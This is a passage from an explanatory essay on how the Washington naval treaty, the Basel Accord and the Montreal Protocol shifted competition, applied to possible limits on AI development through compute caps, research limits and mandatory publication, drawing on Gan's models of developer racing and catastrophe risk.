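The treaty also limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a country could build. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes the lack of restrictions on ships under 10,000 tons as the treaty's most notable gap. Fanning reports that American naval advisers had wanted twice Japan's strength in cruisers, but the treaty set no such ratio. All five navies were soon building cruisers at or near the permitted size. The first two American ships each displaced about 9,100 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns.

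In 1927 a conference in Geneva failed to agree on a cruiser limit, largely because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty. The London treaty exempted warships of up to 600 tons, so Japan designed torpedo boats below that weight and loaded them with heavy weapons. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, and most of its crew died.

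Rivalry also moved to a newer technology. The Washington treaty let countries turn some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Carriers were still experimental in 1922, but 20 years later they did more than battleships to decide the war in the Pacific.

*Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), an opinion article from the Libertarian Institute, says historians usually call the Washington treaty a failure because the Second World War followed it. Drawing on John Jordan's book *Warships After Washington*, the article argues that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five countries fairly well. A 1991 article from the U.S. Naval Institute also presents the naval treaties as mutually beneficial. Naval Gazing also credits the Washington treaty with stopping the naval race and cutting spending, though it accuses Japan of extensive cheating.

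The two sides judge the treaty by different standards. It held back battleship building for about 14 years, until Japan withdrew and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. It didn't resolve the conflict over China and the western Pacific, one of the main reasons these countries wanted battleships.

### Who paid for the Basel Accord

Banks need capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. A bank that can operate with less capital can lend more cheaply. In the 1980s Japan's capital rules were comparatively lenient, and Japanese banks captured more than a third of international lending.

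*International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (Basle Committee, 1988), better known as the Basel Accord, set a common minimum level of capital for international banks. It was meant to make banks sounder and competition between countries fairer. By the end of 1992, a bank's capital had to equal at least 8 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. At least half of this capital had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves.

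The accord used five risk weights, from 0 to 100 percent. A $100 loan to a company counted in full, so it required $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage counted at half its value and required $4, while $100 of US government bonds usually required none. The accord was not legally binding, but national regulators imposed it on their banks, and around 100 countries eventually adopted it.

American politics strongly influenced the accord. Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, and the banks replied that this would put them even further behind their Japanese rivals. According to the Cato Institute, Congress therefore tied the higher requirements to an international agreement. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) goes further, arguing that the accord offered no joint gains and that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. It argues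 that other countries agreed only after the United States used its power in financial markets to rule out keeping the existing arrangements.

The stock market evidence doesn't fit this account well. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63 percent from the accord, while the effects on banks elsewhere were not statistically significant. An earlier study Wagster co-wrote had found losses for American, British and Canadian banks. *The Wealth Effects of the Risk-Based Capital Requirement in Banking* (1990) also found that large banks' shares fell when the plan became public, especially at banks with too little capital.

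Japanese banks may have gained because they could raise capital cheaply. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) cites estimates from the 1980s that equity cost American banks 12 percent a year and Japanese banks 3.2 percent. At those rates, the $4 of core capital behind a $100 company loan would cost an American bank 48 cents a year and a Japanese bank 13 cents. The same requirement could therefore leave Japanese banks with much of their advantage.

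Japan also influenced the accord. Quillin disputes the claim that the United States designed it against Japanese banks, citing Japan's part in the final drafting. The accord let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shares in other companies as supplementary capital, which was especially useful to Japanese banks because they owned large amounts of such shares.

This provision became much less valuable when the Tokyo stock market crashed. Jackson and colleagues report that such gains made up 93 percent of Japanese banks' supplementary capital in 1988 but only 40 percent in 1992. Ito and Sasaki, in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that banks with weaker capital tended to take on more debt that counted as capital and to lend less. Some of the cost therefore fell on companies that needed loans.

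Oatley and Nabors could still be right about what American politicians wanted, because Wagster's results concern what investors expected. Jackson and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers for the Basel Committee and found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the accord had made competition fairer.

### How banks kept the risk and reduced the requirement

Average capital at major banks rose from 9.3 percent of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. Jackson and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase came from the accord and how much from market pressure. They also found that banks were learning to meet the requirement while keeping much of the risk:

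- Loans to strong and weak companies had the same weight. A bank could replace safe loans with riskier ones that paid more interest, and its capital ratio would look the same.
- A 13-month loan to a bank in a poorer country counted in full, but an 11-month loan counted as only 20 percent. Lending to banks in these countries was more heavily short-term than lending to equally rated banks in rich countries.
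- Banks could sell loans to a separate company and promise to cover most of the likely losses themselves.

In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples of such a sale, a bank has $200 in loans and capital equal to 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets. It sells $42 of the loans to a separate company and lends that company $2 to absorb the first losses. The bank's capital ratio rises to 13.9 percent, although it has passed on very little risk. If the separate company makes those loans from the start, the ratio rises to 15 percent, the same as if the bank had sold $40 of loans and all their risk.

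By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of securities outstanding from packaging loans for investors, equal on average to over a quarter of their own loans. Banks had other reasons to sell loans, and researchers had no reliable evidence on whether the accord made banks take more risk overall.

Governments could also loosen the rules for their own banks. A Japanese law of 1998 let banks raise their official capital by revaluing land, which *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) treats as a departure from the international standard. But *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996) found that countries' earlier choices about how to apply the accord didn't systematically favour any one country's banks.

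### How a ban created a market for substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs within about a decade. Members later agreed to end nearly all production and use by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

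The protocol banned CFC imports from countries that stayed out, and later banned exports to them. From 1991, a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Richer countries have contributed more than $4 billion to it. Taxpayers in those countries therefore paid part of the cost, as did customers who had to buy new equipment or more expensive coolants.

The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had long opposed strict limits. It began supporting international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, which accounted for only about 2 percent of its sales. DuPont had worked on substitutes, but these would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were available. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the opportunity to profit from substitutes helps explain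 the company's support for regulation. New science also played a part. DuPont announced its decision to stop less than two weeks after a major scientific review had linked CFCs to ozone loss.

Scarcity could also reward companies for continuing to make CFCs. The United States gave existing makers production permits based on their past output. As the limits tightened, CFC prices would rise and the permit holders could keep the extra profit. Congress introduced a tax in 1990 that recovered some of that profit for the public, starting at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs.

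Competition moved largely to substitutes for CFCs. One important group, HFCs, doesn't damage the ozone layer but strongly warms the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. Some of the competition was illegal. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and scientists traced much of an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012 to eastern China.

Economists disagree about how much the protocol achieved. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argue that countries would have made most of the early cuts anyway. Scott Barrett gives more credit to the trade restrictions, which made staying out costly. Their views are easier to reconcile if early members acted mainly out of self-interest, while the restrictions and the fund brought in the rest.

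The limit on CFCs is helping the ozone layer recover, even though DuPont had a commercial motive for supporting it. A developer such as Anthropic could likewise profit from a rule that favours its safety methods and also reduces the danger. CFC substitutes could cool a refrigerator just as well, but nobody sells a safer replacement for everything a more capable AI model might do. A limit on AI would therefore create fewer winners to support it, unless narrower models could provide many of the same benefits.

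### Where AI developers would compete instead

The design of an AI limit would influence which of a developer's strengths matter most:

| What the limit restricts | Where rivalry could move | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Better algorithms, smaller specialised models, more computing time for each answer | Developers with the best researchers |
| Compute for all research | Running models for customers | Developers with the most chips |
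| Capability of any model | Price and distribution | Followers, and companies that already have many users |
| Release only | Internal use, including secret research | The leader |

A cap on training compute resembles the cap on battleships, because developers would try to get as much capability as possible within the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two thirds a year, then in two years a developer could do with a fixed amount of compute what now takes nine times as much. The cap would also make each improvement in algorithms more valuable, so companies might put more effort into finding them. Such research is hard to inspect.

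Developers could also get around the rules by using separate companies, as banks have done. A developer could pay an independent company to train a model, then buy the right to use it. Two companies could also each train part of a system and join the parts later. To prevent this, a law would need to count the training done by all the companies in such an arrangement together, even when no single company exceeds the limit.

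A cap on research can shift competition towards customers. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower 60, and both spend half on research. If a rule then limits each to 30 units for research, the leader has to cut its research to the follower's level, while the follower doesn't have to change anything. But the leader now has 70 units for customers, up from 50, while the follower still has 30. The leader could use the additional compute to offer faster answers, higher usage limits or lower prices. A rule that limited research to the same percentage of each company's compute would preserve the leader's advantage in research as well.

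If a limit on capability makes the best models about equally capable, customers have less reason to pay extra for one of them. They may choose the cheapest, or the one already built into their phone or office software. This would favour a company such as Google, which controls the Android operating system and a leading search engine, over a developer that depends mainly on having a better model. Companies could still compete for exclusive deals with phone makers, employers and cloud providers, which the limit wouldn't restrict.

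Even under a common rule, developers would still have reason to do secret research because, as Gan points out, a developer that secretly moved ahead would improve its chance of winning the prize. Inspectors would have to keep looking for breaches as long as the prize remained valuable, even if every company appeared to comply at first.

### What happens to prices and new companies

CFC quotas tended to raise prices because they restricted how much companies could sell. A limit on AI research doesn't have to restrict sales of existing models, and could lower their price by freeing chips to run them. A rule that allowed only a few licensed companies to offer advanced models would be more like the CFC quotas, since those companies could charge more without new competitors undercutting them.

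Customers might also get better service from today's models while they waited longer for improved ones. Gan's model of racing developers leaves customers out, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines what they lose. It models a single developer that starts with half its compute in capability research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator wants more compute for safety and must decide whether to take it from customers or from capability research.

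Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the end of the takeoff period, when Gan assumes that the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and may be able to use them for customers. If all those chips can serve customers, the customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent when the period ends, so they would lose more from a delay than from giving up some service earlier. If none of the chips can, their share stays at 45 percent and the regulator should also take compute from research. In Gan's main version, the dividing line between these cases is 63.5 percent.

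Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool it can move between uses, and warns that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. He also cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. With that much compute used elsewhere, a cut in research causes less delay, and the developer loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, even if customers could eventually use all the chips.

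In the main version of Gan's model, customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, and the developer does more of the extra safety work early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, and no AI model is delayed. The best rule Gan tested that could also slow research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. This suggests that modest inconvenience to customers could make AI development much safer, but Gan's model includes no rival that could take customers from a developer that reduces its service. An industrywide rule would reduce that risk. The result also depends on how much Gan assumes customers value additional computing power.

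A ceiling would give new companies time to catch up, but they could no longer win customers by building a clearly better model. They would have to compete on price against companies with more chips and better distribution, and they would also have to pay for tests unless the law exempted small developers. Specialised models might offer them a better opportunity, especially if the ceiling applied only to general-purpose AI.

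### Whether publishing every discovery would end the race

Gan also considers a way to slow developers down without setting a speed limit. Every developer would immediately publish each discovery it made about how to make AI more capable. Gan calls this open source in its ideal form, although it goes further than developers usually mean by the term, since a company can release a model's weights without revealing all the methods it used to train it.

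With immediate publication, all developers build on the same discoveries and finish together. A developer that does more research speeds up its rivals as much as itself, so its chance of winning the prize doesn't improve. Publication also makes each developer weigh benefit against danger in the same proportion as the industry would under a common rule. With three developers, extra research by one brings everyone's finish forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and adds a third as much danger.

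In Gan's model, publication reduces average research to 0.06 percent of compute, the same level as under the common rule. If each developer kept its discoveries private but speed no longer improved its chance of winning the prize, research would fall only to 0.33 percent. The model determines the average but not how much each developer would contribute to the shared research.

Gan identifies three reasons why real publication would fall short:

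- *Delay.* A developer that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. By Gan's formula, a three-month head start would raise its odds against a rival by about 25 percent, and a six-month one by about 57 percent.
- *Private research.* Developers could publish some discoveries and keep the most valuable ones to themselves, which would restore part of the reward for speed.
- *Foreign rivals.* Developers in other countries could use the published discoveries without publishing their own. If developers shared discoveries only within one country, they would have to keep them from leaking abroad.

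Monitoring how much compute developers use for safety would not have the same effect as publication, because it doesn't give rivals access to each other's discoveries. But published methods could also help people who want to build harmful systems deliberately. Gan is mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control, and his model leaves out this danger.

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, which is nearly the opposite of what Gan's ideal requires. This is compatible with Gan's result, because if Anthropic alone published its methods, its rivals could use them to go faster while keeping their own discoveries secret. In Gan's model, developers slow down only because each expects every future advance, including its own, to reach all its rivals immediately.
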